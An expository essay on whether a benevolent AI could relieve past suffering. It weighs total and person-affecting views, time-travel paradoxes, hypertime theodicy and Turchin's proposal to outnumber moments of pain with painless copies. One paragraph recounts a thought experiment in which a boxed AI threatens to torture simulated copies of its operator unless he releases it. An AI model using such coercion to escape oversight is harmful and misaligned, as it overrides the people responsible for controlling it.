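# Should a Friendly AI Try to Relieve Past Suffering? The Total and Person-Affecting Views

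## What relieving past suffering could mean

Relieving past suffering is a peripheral topic in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people. The question is whether anyone could have a reason to do something about pain that is already over, and in particular whether a benevolent artificial intelligence, if one ever existed, should devote resources to it.

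Suppose a woman burned to death in a house fire three hundred years ago. Her last ten minutes were agony, and nobody alive knows her name. Suppose also that a future AI tries to do good and has far more computing power than the people of its time need. Does it have a reason to do anything about her pain?

Alexey Turchin, a writer on existential risk, came to the question from a similar case. His forum post *Curing past sufferings and preventing s-risks via indexical uncertainty* begins with screams he once heard at night from a burning house. (An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an enormous scale, and indexical uncertainty is uncertainty about which of several matching observers one is.) He proposes that the AI make many copies of a suffering person, at the moment of pain or just after it, and give each copy a next moment in which the pain fades.

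### Undoing, dilution and compensation

In a burns ward, relieving pain means making it weaker or shorter while it lasts. Nobody can do that for the woman in the fire, because her pain is not going on any more. Anyone who talks of relieving it must have something else in mind, and there are at least three candidates:

- *Undoing* is making it the case that a past event did not happen. Example: the AI acts, and as a result there never was a fire.
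- *Dilution* is making a bad experience a smaller share of all the experiences of a person or a population, without removing it. Example: the AI brings about so many pleasant years, for her or for others, that ten minutes of burning become a vanishing fraction of the whole.
- *Compensation* is giving the person who suffered a later good that counts in the same life. Example: the AI somehow brings the woman back and gives her the decades with her children that the fire took from her.

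Of the three, only undoing would leave less agony in the history of the world. It would also leave nothing to compensate, because if the fire never happened, the woman suffered no loss.

Dilution and compensation are easier to confuse, because the same act can do both. A thousand happy years for the revived woman would make her ten minutes a smaller part of her life and would also be a good she receives. But if the AI creates a billion happy strangers, it dilutes the pain in the population without compensating anyone. If it gives her one day with the people she loved, that day might matter to her a great deal, though it hardly changes the share of her life she spent in pain.

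Dilution is also ambiguous about what the suffering should be a small fraction of. If it is her whole lifetime, ten minutes of agony in thirty years are already only about one part in 1.6 million. Turchin explains in a reply under his post that he instead wants to dilute what comes after the moment of suffering, so that most of the moments that could count as her next one are good.

Most disputes on this subject arise because people confuse undoing, dilution and compensation, as in the discussion of Turchin's post. The post describes undoing when it speaks of making past suffering "non-existent" and of a method that would "undo" the pain of all past animals, including the dinosaurs. Under questioning, Turchin grants that the AI cannot reduce the number of suffering moments and describes the aim as an immediate way out of each one. One commenter says the closest thing he can imagine is to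 "dilute" the pain with happier copies. Another objects that the person who suffered still suffered, and adds that good experiences elsewhere might outweigh this. This is a strong objection to undoing but not to compensation, which assumes that the suffering happened. Similarly, an argument that a good later life would be worth having does not show that the fire has been undone.

### The AI, the moment and what follows it

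A *friendly AI*, or benevolent AI, is a hypothetical superintelligent system that reliably acts for the good of sentient beings. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which discusses how to design such a system. The Alignment Forum's entry *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* dates the shift to the term "AI alignment" to around 2015. The older name is still useful here because the question is what benevolence would require of a system that already has it.

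Turchin and his critics count suffering in *observer-moments*, each a brief stretch of one subject's experience, such as a second of pain. Nick Bostrom defines the term in *Observation Selection Theory*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*, as part of a theory of how people should reason about their own place in the world. He doesn't fix the length of a moment, and argues that any length will do if the moments are equal and short enough for the problem. In his example, a man with severe amnesia spends two hours in one room and one hour in another. Whether a moment lasts five seconds or an hour, the first room contains twice as many of them. Similarly, the woman's ten minutes can be counted as 600 one-second moments or 120 five-second moments, and she suffers the same amount either way.

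Bostrom also suggests, more tentatively, that the slices should be equal in *subjective* time, which is measured by the amount of thought and experience rather than by the clock. If two computers ran the same mind at different speeds, the faster one would then produce more observer-moments per second. An AI trying to outnumber bad moments with good ones could therefore add good moments by running minds faster as well as by running more of them.

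A *continuation* of an observer-moment is a later observer-moment that remembers the earlier one as its own past, together with whatever follows that later moment. In ordinary life each moment has a single line of continuation, as when the person who goes to bed tonight remembers this morning. The woman's last moment in the fire had none, as far as anyone knows. If an AI could make a mind that remembered the fire as its own past, her last moment would have a continuation, and a thousand such minds would give it a thousand. The definition requires only memory and deliberately leaves open whether a continuation is the same person as the one who suffered.

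### Three ways of ranking outcomes

Judging whether the AI would make anything better by diluting or compensating requires a standard for comparing outcomes. Philosophers usually describe an outcome by listing the people in it and giving each a number for how good their whole life is for them. Zero means a life that is neither good nor bad to live, and a negative number means a bad one.

On the *total view*, an outcome is better when the sum of welfare in it, over all times and subjects, is larger. On the *average view*, it is better when welfare per person is higher. Hilary Greaves, in *Population axiology*, writes the two as value functions. For an outcome $X$ with $|X|$ people and average welfare $\bar{X}$, they are

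$$V_{\text{total}}(X) = |X|\,\bar{X}, \qquad V_{\text{average}}(X) = \bar{X}.$$

On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. Greaves quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan for the idea behind this view: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

Suppose two people exist, each with a life at +10. The table shows what happens if one of them becomes better off or if a new person joins them.

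| Change | Total welfare | Average welfare | Effect on the original two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 20 | 10 | none |
| One of the two rises to +12 | 22 | 11 | better for one |
| A third person is added at +5 | 25 | 8.3 | none |
| A third person is added at −5 | 15 | 5 | none |

The three views agree that helping someone is an improvement when nobody is added. They disagree about adding the third person at +5, which raises the total, lowers the average, and is better for nobody who would exist without her.

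The third person has a life worth living, so a person-affecting view needs a second premise to deny that her own welfare makes the outcome better. As the introductory article *Population Ethics* explains, defenders of such views often add that a person's welfare in an outcome where she exists cannot be compared with her welfare in one where she does not. Existing is then not better for her than never existing. Awkwardly, the premise also implies that adding a miserable life, as in the last row of the table, does not make the outcome worse. Greaves notes that even people drawn to neutrality about happy additions may think that a life of uncompensated pain does make it worse. Person-affecting views also differ over whose welfare counts: that of people alive now, of everyone who is ever actual, or only of *necessary people*, who exist at some time whichever option is chosen.

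A population axiology ranks outcomes with different populations. Greaves stresses that these outcomes are whole histories of the universe, from the remote past to the remote future, not states of the world at a particular date. The woman in the fire is therefore among the people counted, and the figure for her life includes her ten minutes, even though she died centuries before the AI existed.

The other is that the unit is a life, whereas much of the debate about Turchin's proposal is about moments. One commenter says he mostly cares about observer-moments and not about what happens to individuals apart from them. Someone who thinks that way can still add up welfare, but won't think it especially important which moments belong to whom.

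Theories about adding people are relevant here, even though the woman has already lived, because it is unclear which row of the table describes her rescue. If the person the AI creates is the woman who burned, the AI has made an existing life longer and perhaps better, which is like raising one of the two people to +12. If the person is somebody new who merely remembers the fire, the AI has added a third person.

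### Judging from outside and from within a life

Someone who applies the total or the average view looks at a history from outside and asks how much suffering, and how much of everything else, it contains. People looking at their own lives from inside ask what they face next. A hospital case in Derek Parfit's *Rationality and Time* (1984) shows how far the answers to these two questions can diverge.

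Parfit imagines a patient who needs a safe but extremely painful operation. The patient has to cooperate with the surgeon, so he cannot have an anaesthetic, and afterwards a drug makes him forget the operation. He wakes up and asks whether he has had it yet. The nurse knows that he is one of two patients, but not which. One suffered for ten hours yesterday and is finished, and the other will suffer for one hour later today. Parfit says that in the patient's place he would be greatly relieved to learn that he had already suffered for ten hours, even though, judged from outside, that life is worse by nine hours of agony.

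The amnesia makes the comparison fair, because without it the patient would have painful memories of yesterday but none of today. But Parfit's preference doesn't depend on the amnesia. In a second version, the patient remembers suffering yesterday but not for how long. Either he suffered for five hours and is done, or he suffered for two hours and has one more to come. Parfit again prefers the larger amount of suffering, provided that it is all in the past. Philosophers still disagree about whether this preference is rational.

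People ask the inside question about other people's pain as well as their own, so it is not simply selfish. Several philosophers had predicted that people would drop it when the pain was someone else's. Greene, Latham and colleagues (2021), in *On Preferring that Overall, Things are Worse*, tested this prediction with a story about an astronaut whose food dispenser serves a meal he hates, either ten times in the past or once tomorrow. Of the participants who imagined themselves as the astronaut, 62.5% preferred the ten past meals. When the astronaut was someone else, 77.1% preferred them for him. With favourite meals, about 65% in each group also chose ten in the past over one in the future, so people do not treat the past as worthless. Eating a bad meal is far less serious than burning to death, and the final sample was 302 Americans recruited online. Still, the experiment is good evidence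 that people can take up the individual's standpoint on behalf of another.

The woman could burn for the same ten minutes in two different histories. In one she dies, and in the other her last burning moment has a continuation, who finds herself unhurt in a cool room and goes on to live well. The amount of agony is equal. A person who holds the total view may prefer the second history because it contains more good, but would be just as pleased if the woman died and an unrelated stranger got the same good years. From the woman's standpoint during the fire, the stranger's years are no help. Turchin appeals to that standpoint when he insists that his scheme would be a salvation for "any particular observer", while conceding that a total utilitarian will not feel the difference. The commenter who replies that any link to a historical sufferer is irrelevant is judging from outside that standpoint.

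Unlike the woman, however, Parfit's patient is alive and waiting for the nurse to come back with news about the rest of his day. It is far from obvious that a moment an AI creates centuries later could be what the woman experiences next.

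## The view that only present and future suffering can be reduced

Most people who hear about the woman in the fire will say that the AI is three hundred years too late to help her. They can agree that her ten minutes of agony were as bad as ten such minutes would be today. But nothing anyone does now will reduce her pain, so nobody has a reason to try to relieve it.

This position doesn't depend on indifference to the past. Someone who holds the total view counts the woman's pain in full and still reaches the same conclusion, because the pain is there in every history the AI could bring about. Write $P$ for the welfare in everything that has happened so far, and $F_A$ and $F_B$ for the welfare that follows if the AI takes option $A$ or option $B$. Then

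$$V_{\text{total}}(A) - V_{\text{total}}(B) = (P + F_A) - (P + F_B) = F_A - F_B.$$

The past is the same whichever option an AI chooses, so it should not affect the choice. If two AIs have the same futures open to them, they should choose the same one, even if one AI has a horrifying history behind it and the other a pleasant one.

On the average view, past suffering can affect whether it is better to add a person, even though adding her doesn't change that suffering. Suppose only two people have ever lived, one at +10 and one at −10. Adding a third at +5 raises the average from 0 to about 1.7. If both had lived at +10, adding the same person would lower the average. Critics find this dependence on the past absurd, since the happiness of the ancient Egyptians seems irrelevant to whether anyone should have a child today.

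The default position is therefore best stated narrowly, as a claim about relief. Past pain might still give people reasons to mourn, to apologise, or to do something for the person who suffered. On this view, though, it can't give them a reason to reduce it, because no act can make past pain less. "Less" here could be measured against two different baselines, and only one of them makes the claim a matter of logic.

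### Changing the past and affecting it

Lewis (1976), in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, argues that time travel is possible but that no traveller could change the past. Bernstein, in *Paradoxes of Time Travel to the Future*, describes Lewis's views as the default in the philosophical literature. For Lewis, a thing changes when its earlier stages differ from its later ones. A candle that is tall at noon and short at one o'clock has changed. A single moment has no earlier and later stages, so its events, like numbers, cannot change.

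Lewis's example is Tim, who hates his grandfather, travels back to 1920 and lies in wait to shoot him one winter day in 1921. The grandfather died in bed in 1957. Tim has an excellent rifle, a clear view and plenty of practice, but he fails for some commonplace reason, such as a noise or a loss of nerve. Lewis argues that there is only one 1921, which included Tim all along, rather than an "original" one in which the grandfather lived and a "new" one in which Tim can kill him. If Tim succeeded, his grandfather would both die and not die in 1921.

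Lewis thinks the word "can" is ambiguous when we ask whether Tim can kill his grandfather. Saying that something can happen means that it fits with certain facts, and speakers vary in which facts they have in mind. The killing fits with the facts about Tim's rifle and his aim, but not with the fact that his grandfather lived until 1957. Similarly, an AI that travelled back to the woman's house with a fire hose could save her in the sense that it had the right equipment, but it would still fail, since she burned.

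Lewis adds that the present and the future can't be changed either. A doctor who gives a patient morphine makes the evening less painful than it would have been without her, but she doesn't alter an evening that was already painful. A time traveller could affect the past in the same sense, by making it different from how it would have been if he had stayed at home.

Nobody can make the woman's pain less than it was, but logic equally guarantees that nobody can make tomorrow's pain less than it will be. The default position needs the further claim that nobody can now make her pain less than it would otherwise have been. That claim is true if a cause can't come after its effect, and as far as anyone knows it can't, at least on the scale of people and fires. The position is therefore well supported, but by what we know about causes and not by logic alone.

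The British philosopher Michael Dummett defended the idea of affecting the past in his 1964 paper "Bringing About the Past". *The Promise of a New Past* (Lebens and Goldschmidt, 2017) discusses his treatment of a rule in the Mishnah, a second-century collection of Jewish law. Under the rule, a traveller who hears screams from the city ahead prays in vain if he asks that they not come from his own household. On the usual reading, this is because someone is already hurt and God cannot make it someone else. Dummett replied that a God who knows the future could act on the prayer before the traveller says it. The past wouldn't change, but the prayer could be part of why the traveller's family is safe.

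The traveller's prayer makes sense partly because he doesn't know who is screaming. Dummett thought an agent could intentionally bring about past events only if his knowledge was limited in some such way. Garrett (2016), in *Dummett on Bringing About the Past*, argues that no such limit is necessary. Either way, an agent who already knows that the woman died in agony also knows that every attempt to prevent it failed. If an AI could act backwards in time, it could only hope to prevent suffering it didn't already know about.

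### Nanobots through a wormhole

*Back to the Future*, a longer version of Turchin's proposal, describes how an AI might try to reduce past suffering. The AI would use a wormhole, a hypothetical tunnel between distant regions of space and time. Turchin expects the opening to be very narrow and the gravity around it very strong, so the AI would send a single nanobot that can copy itself. The nanobot would probably come out near the beginning of the universe. Its descendants would eventually reach Earth, hide in people's brains, and switch off any suffering that became unbearable. They would have to stay hidden, or they might alter history so much that nobody built the AI that sent them.

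Lewis could accept this story only if the nanobots were in our past all along, and there is good evidence that they weren't. People who survive severe burns often remember unbearable pain, as did patients who had surgery before there were anaesthetics, so nothing switched their pain off. One could suppose that the nanobots help only people who are about to die and can't report it. Then the woman's last minutes were never as bad as they looked, but we have no reason to believe this beyond wanting it to be true.

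Turchin himself doesn't claim that the nanobots would help her. He expects the effects of even small interventions to spread, and concedes that "we don't save our past, but the past of some other similar world". Lewis draws the same conclusion about a version of Tim's story in which history branches. If Tim leaves one branch and shoots his grandfather in another, the grandfather lives in the first and dies in the second, and Tim has changed neither branch.

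Turchin adds that travellers from another world very likely saved our past in turn, but the memories of burn survivors are evidence against this too. His scheme might still be worth carrying out, because on the total view preventing agony in a similar world is as good as preventing it here. But that would be ordinary prevention that benefits somebody else, and the woman who burned in our history would have suffered just as much.

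### A second dimension of time

Lewis leaves aside the possibility that time has two dimensions. If it did, an event that is momentary along one dimension might have different stages along the other, and then perhaps it could change.

Lebens and Goldschmidt use this possibility to defend two nineteenth-century Hasidic teachings. Rabbi Tzadok HaKohen taught that God will one day erase the sins of the penitent from history, not merely from memory. On their reading, his teacher Rabbi Mordechai Yosef Leiner went further and held that God will remove all evil from the past, including the natural kind such as disease. They argue for the possibility of this in four steps:

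1. Several theories of time imply that time itself changes. On the *growing block* theory, for example, the past and the present exist but the future doesn't, so reality gets bigger as new moments are added.
2. A change in time seems to need a further dimension in which it can take place. They call this dimension *hypertime*. The block is smaller at one point in hypertime and larger at a later point.
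3. If the block can grow at one end, it could presumably change in other ways. They borrow the idea of a "morphing block" from the philosopher Hud Hudson.
4. The block could therefore contain an evil event at one point in hypertime and lack it at a later point.

In the woman's case, this means history could contain a fire on a certain night at one point in hypertime, but at a later point in hypertime, that same night could pass without a fire.

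Lebens and Goldschmidt introduce extra tenses to avoid contradiction when they say that the fire took place and that it never did. After the revision, the fire *hyper-was* the case, since history contained it at an earlier point in hypertime, but it never *was* the case, since history no longer contains it. In comments on the paper, Seacord and Hochstetter object that the contradiction comes back, because God can't remove an event from our timeline unless it existed there. This objection seems to fail if hypertime exists. Similarly, an author who cuts a chapter from a manuscript can say without contradiction that the manuscript used to have the chapter and now doesn't.

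A more serious difficulty is that the fire is still there at the earlier point in hypertime. Lebens and Goldschmidt first consider adding a third dimension in which God could revise hypertime, then a fourth, and so on endlessly. They acknowledge the problem that if a timeless God had removed an evil from every level, nobody should be able to observe it now. Hudson, commenting on their paper, adds that the original evil would stay where it was, because each new level contains a revised version of the level below but doesn't change the unrevised one.

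They prefer what they call the *scene-changing theory*. Past, present and future events all exist, like scenery along a very long stage, and the present is a spotlight that moves across it. While the audience watches the lit part, the crew can rearrange the scenery in the dark. The theory also includes *hyper-presentism*, on which only the present point of hypertime exists. So once God takes the fire off the stage, no earlier version of the stage with the fire on it exists. The timeline keeps only the property of having once contained the fire.

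### Whether the removed pain is gone

Faul (2020), in *Can God Promise Us a New Past?*, doubts that revising the past would eliminate any evil. If someone cuts the red half off a red and green pencil, the pencil is green all over, but it is still true that it had a red part. Likewise, after the revision, it is still true that the evil hyper-existed. If that is enough for the evil to count, God has not eliminated it. If it isn't enough, because hyper-past things no longer exist, God had no need to revise the past. On *presentism*, the ordinary view that only present things exist, past evils no longer exist either, so by the same standard they wouldn't count.

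Goldschmidt and Lebens (2020), in *Hyper-Past Evils*, reply that the two cases differ in what makes the evil bad. On the scene-changing theory, the past is as real as the present, and its horrors are bad because they are still going on there. Once God removes them, they aren't going on anywhere, and the property that takes their place is harmless. A presentist can't draw this distinction, because on his view both past and hyper-past evils are just properties of what exists now, so exchanging one for the other would be no improvement.

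The reply works for someone who thinks the woman's pain is bad because it still exists. But it is more natural to think the pain is bad because of what it was like for her, and a later revision doesn't change that. At the earlier point in hypertime, she burned for ten minutes and felt all of it. After the revision, her pain would be in the past of hypertime, much as it was in the past of ordinary time once the fire ended.

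Lebens and Goldschmidt also need the erased events to have mattered. They believe God lets people use their freedom badly and then has them rewrite the bad parts, so that the good that remains is their own work. Faul objects that a good God who could end up with a history free of evil would have created it from the start. Goldschmidt and Lebens answer that hyper-past evils make it possible for the good to be people's own work. Their position is uncomfortable because it holds that the erased events were real enough to do this but aren't real enough to count as evils.

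Hollingsworth (2024), in *Eschatology, the Elimination of Evil, and the Ontology of Time*, asks which theories of time are compatible with the promise, common to Judaism, Christianity and Islam, that God will finally eliminate evil. He argues that no theory on which past moments exist is compatible with it. On *eternalism*, the view that all times are equally real, Ignatius of Antioch, an early Christian martyr, may one day live in God's kingdom, but lions are still mauling him at an earlier time that is just as real. The same problem arises for the growing block and moving spotlight theories, on which past moments also exist. Hollingsworth also rejects the hypertime solution and recommends presentism, because on that view past evils no longer exist.

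If that is enough to eliminate evil, then evils are eliminated all the time, as when a headache stops. Hollingsworth accepts that statements about past sins remain true on presentism, so it remains true that lions mauled Ignatius. Faul similarly points out that if someone asked God at the end of history whether the world had contained evil, the natural answer would be yes, a great deal.

Whether eternalism or presentism is true makes no practical difference to an AI. If eternalism is true, the woman's pain exists at its own time and nobody can alter it, and if presentism is true, there is no pain left to alter. Only hypertime would make it possible to change the past, and Lebens and Goldschmidt claim only that their theory might be true for all we know. They also give the power to revise the past to God. An AI would exist within the timeline, and their account doesn't explain how something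 within the timeline could gain that power.

### What undoing would do to everyone else

Even if an AI could undo the fire, it might have good reason not to. Each person develops from a particular egg and sperm, so a couple who conceived an hour later would almost certainly have had a different child. If the woman had survived, she would have talked to her neighbours, gone to the market and perhaps had more children. This would have slightly changed when other people met, married and conceived children, and the changes would have spread with each generation. After three hundred years, almost everyone now alive would never have been born, and different people would exist instead.

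The same problem arises for Lebens and Goldschmidt, who admit that if Adam had never sinned, history might have gone so differently that none of us existed. Hollingsworth gives a smaller example. Tracy has sex outside marriage, which he counts as a sin, and gives birth to James, who grows up to be a penitent believer. If God erases Tracy's sin, we need another explanation of how James came to exist. Lebens and Goldschmidt answer that God could write a new history in which each of us still comes into existence. They suggest that this is easier if people could have had different origins. An AI that merely prevented a fire and let events take their course would have no such way to ensure that the same people came into existence.

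The table gives an example with invented numbers. The woman's life is at +20 if she burns and +60 if she doesn't, and a thousand people are born later either way.

| | The fire happens | The AI undoes the fire |
|---|---|---|
| The woman | +20 | +60 |
| A thousand people born after the fire | +10 each | never exist |
| A thousand different people | never exist | +10 each |
| Total welfare | 10,020 | 10,060 |

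On the total view, undoing the fire is better by 40. The disappearance of a thousand people is no loss, because a thousand others replace them at the same level. But a small drop in the replacements' welfare would reverse this result. If their lives averaged +9.95, the total would be 10,010 and undoing the fire would make things worse. The larger the later population, the less her pain matters to the comparison. With billions of people born since, an AI that followed the total view would mostly be judging whether the new history would contain slightly happier people than the old one, and it would need to predict the whole of that history to find out.

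Person-affecting views differ on this case. If only necessary people count, the later population doesn't matter, since none of them exist in both histories. The woman exists in both and would be better off without the fire, so the AI should undo it, even if the replacements had lives worth only +1 each and the total fell from 10,020 to 1,060.

Someone who counts everyone in the actual history has to decide whether undoing the fire would be worse for the thousand people who would disappear. If existing can't be compared with never existing, undoing the fire is not worse for them, and again only the woman's gain counts. If the two can be compared, and never existing counts as zero, the thousand people lose a total of 10,000 and the woman gains 40.

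Undoing the fire does seem worse for at least some of them. In the hypertime story they have already lived, or at least hyper-lived, so removing them seems more like taking a life away than like failing to have a child. Seacord and Hochstetter say that eliminating evil would not justify losing most of the world's inhabitants. The theologian R. T. Mullins, commenting on the same paper, objects that people who suffered need healing and justice, and that deleting the parts of their lives in which they suffered gives them neither.

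A time traveller of the kind Lewis describes would not make anyone disappear, because whatever he does in the past is already part of the one history that produced everyone alive today.

### Whether past pain matters less

On a stronger version of the default position, the woman's pain cannot be relieved and also matters less because it is over. Parfit's hospital patient may seem to support this, because he hopes that he had ten hours of pain yesterday rather than that he will have one hour later today.

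But suppose someone had asked him a week earlier, when both operations lay ahead. He would have preferred the one-hour operation. If someone asks him again next week, when either operation would be over, he will have no reason to wish that he had suffered for ten hours. He prefers the longer operation only when it would be behind him and the shorter one would still be to come. His preference changes because the amount of pain he still has to face changes, but ten hours of agony can't be worse than one hour in one week and better the next. His relief at the nurse's news would be understandable, but it doesn't show that the life with ten hours of agony is better.

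The astronaut experiment by Greene, Latham and colleagues doesn't show this either. Participants preferred unpleasant experiences to be in the past rather than the future, for someone else as well as for themselves, but they were saying what they would want for him at a particular time. A person could share that preference and still agree, as an impartial judge, that ten disgusting meals are worse than one.

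Parfit remarked that the preference weakens when the pain is that of someone we love. A son who learns that his mother spent her last month in agony will hardly feel better to hear that it ended last week. People have little reason to grieve over bad meals, so the experiment is a poor test of such cases. Turchin's distress about the girl he heard in the burning house is closer to the son's than to the patient's, since it hasn't faded even though he knows her pain is over.

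The distinction would matter a great deal to an AI that could affect the past. Suppose it could spare either one stranger ten hours of agony three hundred years ago or another stranger one hour tomorrow, with no other effects on anyone. It would help the second stranger if it shared the patient's preference, but the first if it judged impartially.

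## Turchin's proposal to rescue past sufferers by making copies

In Turchin's main proposal, the AI would create many painless continuations of each past moment of pain. It would do this in its own era, without needing a wormhole or changing what happened. Turchin thinks a sufferer can expect her pain to stop if these continuations make up nearly all the moments that could come next for her.

### Where the idea comes from

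The proposal grew out of Turchin's work on bringing back the dead. In a reply under an earlier forum post, *Resurrection of the dead via multiverse-wide acausal cooperation*, he suggested that we may be obliged to resurrect all possible minds, to save them from improbable timelines in which a malevolent AI tortures people. He published the idea on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum on 27 September 2018. His paper *Back to the Future* is a later, revised account. Its third version is undated but cites work from October 2020.

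In his paper, Turchin mainly wants to show that torture by a malevolent AI would be curable in theory, so fear of it need not stop people from developing AI. He argues that the same method would also work for pain that is already over.

Turchin recommends a blog post by Scott Alexander, *The Hour I First Believed*, as an introduction to the basic concepts. Alexander published it on 1 April 2018, partly as a joke. In it he describes an idea of Stuart Armstrong's, which Alexander calls "simulation capture". An AI locked in a box tells its operator that five minutes ago it made a million conscious copies of him, that they are all hearing this same message, and that it will torture them unless he lets it out. The operator can't tell whether he is the original, and if he goes by numbers, he is almost certainly a copy.

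Alexander then imagines superintelligences in separate universes that can't communicate but can predict one another, so they form a pact to pursue all their values together. They have no power in a universe like ours, but they could simulate a thousand copies of someone who lives here. Alexander thinks this would be simplest at the moment of death, when nothing would be left behind. In his story the copies are a way to reward people for good behaviour, and he doesn't suggest using them to relieve past pain.

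### The first version

Let $S(t)$ be a moment of intense suffering at time $t$. In *Curing past sufferings and preventing s-risks via indexical uncertainty*, the AI follows roughly these steps:

1. $S(t)$ occurs somewhere the AI can't reach.
2. The AI creates 1,000 copies of $S(t)$, including the pain.
3. None of the 1,001 sufferers can tell whether she is the original, so each thinks she is probably a copy.
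4. The AI gives each copy a next moment, $S'(t+1)$, in which the pain starts to fade.
5. Each copy goes on to a life that gets happier and happier. The AI merges some of these lives to save computation.
6. The original has another moment of pain, $S(t+1)$, and the AI repeats the procedure for that moment.

The third step relies on the *self-sampling assumption*, the rule that one should reason as if one were drawn at random from all observers in one's reference class. Here the reference class is the 1,001 sufferers, so the probability of being a copy is

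$$\frac{1000}{1001} \approx 0.999.$$

In an online discussion, Turchin gives the example of a man awaiting execution in a remote fortress. If someone makes 1,000 exact copies of him in a safe place, he should think the odds are 1,000 to 1 that he is outside the fortress. Turchin concludes that the copying saves him without anyone going near the fortress.

The steps are in logical order, so the second can come centuries after the first. The woman in the fire has suffered all 600 seconds of her agony before the AI starts work, so it could work on those seconds in any order, or all at once.

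### Why Turchin revised it

In the first version, every copy of $S(t)$ is in agony too. Turchin acknowledged in the original post that, from a purely utilitarian perspective, his method would multiply suffering by a thousand. He suggested discounting very short pains, because a tenth of a second of intense pain is bearable.

One commenter replied that pain for a tenth of a second is about a tenth as bad as pain for a second. People may cope better with an injury if they expect the pain to end soon, but the copies couldn't expect this unless the original did, because giving them that expectation would mean they were no longer copies. The discount depends on this expectation, so it doesn't apply to the first version of the proposal.

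Other commenters objected to the plan as a whole. One said it seemed indistinguishable from torturing people at random. Another compared the AI to someone who decides to have children, abuses them while they are small and then stops. The parent could argue that abused children everywhere now have a chance of being his, and so can hope that the abuse will end, but nobody would accept this excuse.

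Turchin changed the algorithm during these exchanges, and in the paper he says that his peers "correctly rejected" the first version. He also objects to that version because an AI that doesn't know which malevolent AIs exist would have to model them and create their victims to save them, even if there were no malevolent AIs.

### Copying the next moment instead

In the revised version, the AI starts with 1,000 copies of $S'(t+1)$ rather than copies of $S(t)$. $S'(t+1)$ is a moment that remembers the pain at $t$ but in which the pain has stopped or become much weaker. Turchin imagines a woman dying of cancer at midnight. The AI creates 1,000 copies of her as she would be one second later, except that they learn they are cured. At midnight, she is supposed to wonder which of the possible next moments will be hers, not whether she is already a copy, and to give a probability of about 0.999 to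 being cured.

A sudden change from agony to bliss might break the connection between the two moments. Turchin therefore proposes that the AI reduce the pain gradually, though he expects this to amount to instant relief for the kind of pain humans can feel. The AI would then treat the memories, which could themselves be traumatic.

The revised version requires the AI to produce a mind that remembers burning without making anyone burn. In *You Only Live Twice*, Turchin discusses a similar problem for an AI that resurrects people by simulating human history. He proposes that the AI switch off experience whenever pain passes a threshold and estimate how the pain would have changed the person's mind. He admits that the more suffering the simulation leaves out, the less faithfully it will reproduce people. Where the AI can't predict the effects of pain, it could choose them at random. For example,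 if someone has a toothache all night and must decide in the morning whether to pay for an implant, the AI could skip the night and pick the decision at random.

The woman in the fire was in pain for 600 seconds. Another second of pain followed each of the first 599, and the AI's painless continuations would have to outnumber it, but she experienced nothing after the last. Turchin notes that resurrection doesn't require many copies, because there is little or nothing left of the dying person to outnumber. He regards resurrecting the dead and curing past suffering as a single technology.

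### Starting before the pain

Turchin also describes a variant in which the AI starts from $S(t-1)$, the last moment before the pain begins. The AI creates many painless continuations of that moment, so that a person at $t-1$ would be unlikely to find herself in the painful moment $S(t)$ next. These continuations wouldn't need to remember any pain.

For the woman in the fire, this would mean starting from the second before the flames reached her. It would do little for her after that, because every later moment of agony follows another. Turchin says the variant helps people avoid falling into hell but is less effective at getting them out.

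### The assumptions

All the versions depend on several controversial assumptions, which Turchin states openly.

Turchin assumes that everything possible exists, a view he calls *modal realism*. It implies that a malevolent AI is torturing a copy of every living person somewhere, but also that benevolent AIs in many universes can share the work of rescue. A weaker assumption might be enough. *Forever and Again* (Turchin, 2018) bases a related argument about immortality on the assumption that the universe is very large.

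If everything possible exists, painless continuations of the woman's agony exist already. Turchin argues that the AI should still make more, because they are extremely rare and its task is to make them common. For every cancer patient, for example, there is some universe in which a doctor is about to announce a cure, but almost no patient should expect to hear it.

**Identity is copy-friendly.** On this view, a sufficiently similar copy with the right memories is the same person as the original. Turchin states the condition for two successive moments, $O_1$ and $O_2$, as

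$$\text{memory}(O_2) = O_1.$$

Turchin's proposal assumes that a copy can be the same person as a past sufferer even if no physical process connects them. If identity requires a continuous brain or a causal connection, the AI's copies are new people who remember somebody else's pain.

The *measure* of an observer-moment is how much it counts when someone works out where she should expect to find herself. Turchin assumes that a second of digital experience has the same measure as a second of biological experience, so only the number of copies matters. He concedes that this may be false, for example because minds that use more energy might count for more. If one biological second had the same measure as 1,000 digital seconds, 1,000 copies would give the woman only an even chance of relief. Turchin expects a superintelligence to find out what determines measure and adjust its methods.

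The revised version of Turchin's proposal requires the self-sampling assumption to hold for future moments, so that people should treat their next moment, as well as their present one, as a random draw from all its candidates. Turchin mentions rival approaches on which people should ask which strategy has the best results overall, rather than which copy they are likely to be. He suggests that a sufferer unsure about the philosophy might still give the method a 10 to 50 per cent chance of working.

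Turchin's proposal assumes that benevolent AIs far outnumber malevolent ones. Otherwise a malevolent AI could use the same method to take people out of paradise, by creating even more continuations in which they are in pain. Turchin supposes that malevolent AIs arise only from unlikely mistakes, such as a minus sign in an AI's goals that should have been a plus, and that benevolent AIs have perhaps a million times their resources. AIs that kill everyone painlessly don't affect this comparison. As evidence, he notes that most people are not in agony now, which would be surprising if most observers were held by torturers. But he admits that a malevolent AI could still succeed if it spent a whole universe's resources on one randomly chosen victim.

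### Rescuing people nobody remembers

No record of the woman in the fire survives, so the AI doesn't know whose pain to relieve or what she would remember. Turchin proposes generating minds at random until every possible sufferer is included.

Turchin takes the idea from Paul Almond, who in 2006 imagined a technician who has lost the file of someone's brain scan. The technician fills a new file with random bits from a quantum generator. If every quantum outcome happens in some branch of reality, the lost person comes back in one of them. But most of the other branches will contain gibberish or a damaged mind. If a scan takes $10^{15}$ bits, only one branch in $2^{10^{15}}$ will contain the right person.

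Turchin proposes to narrow the search by starting from a general model of the human mind and adding everything the AI knows. *Resurrection of the dead via multiverse-wide acausal cooperation* fills the remaining gaps with help from other universes. In Turchin's example, Bob wants to bring back a friend but can't remember whether the friend was called John Smith or John Simpson. Bob tosses a quantum coin and creates whichever man it selects. In another universe, where the other man died, a copy of Bob does the same. Each Bob has a 50% chance of bringing back his own friend, but across the two universes Smith and Simpson each return with their full weight.

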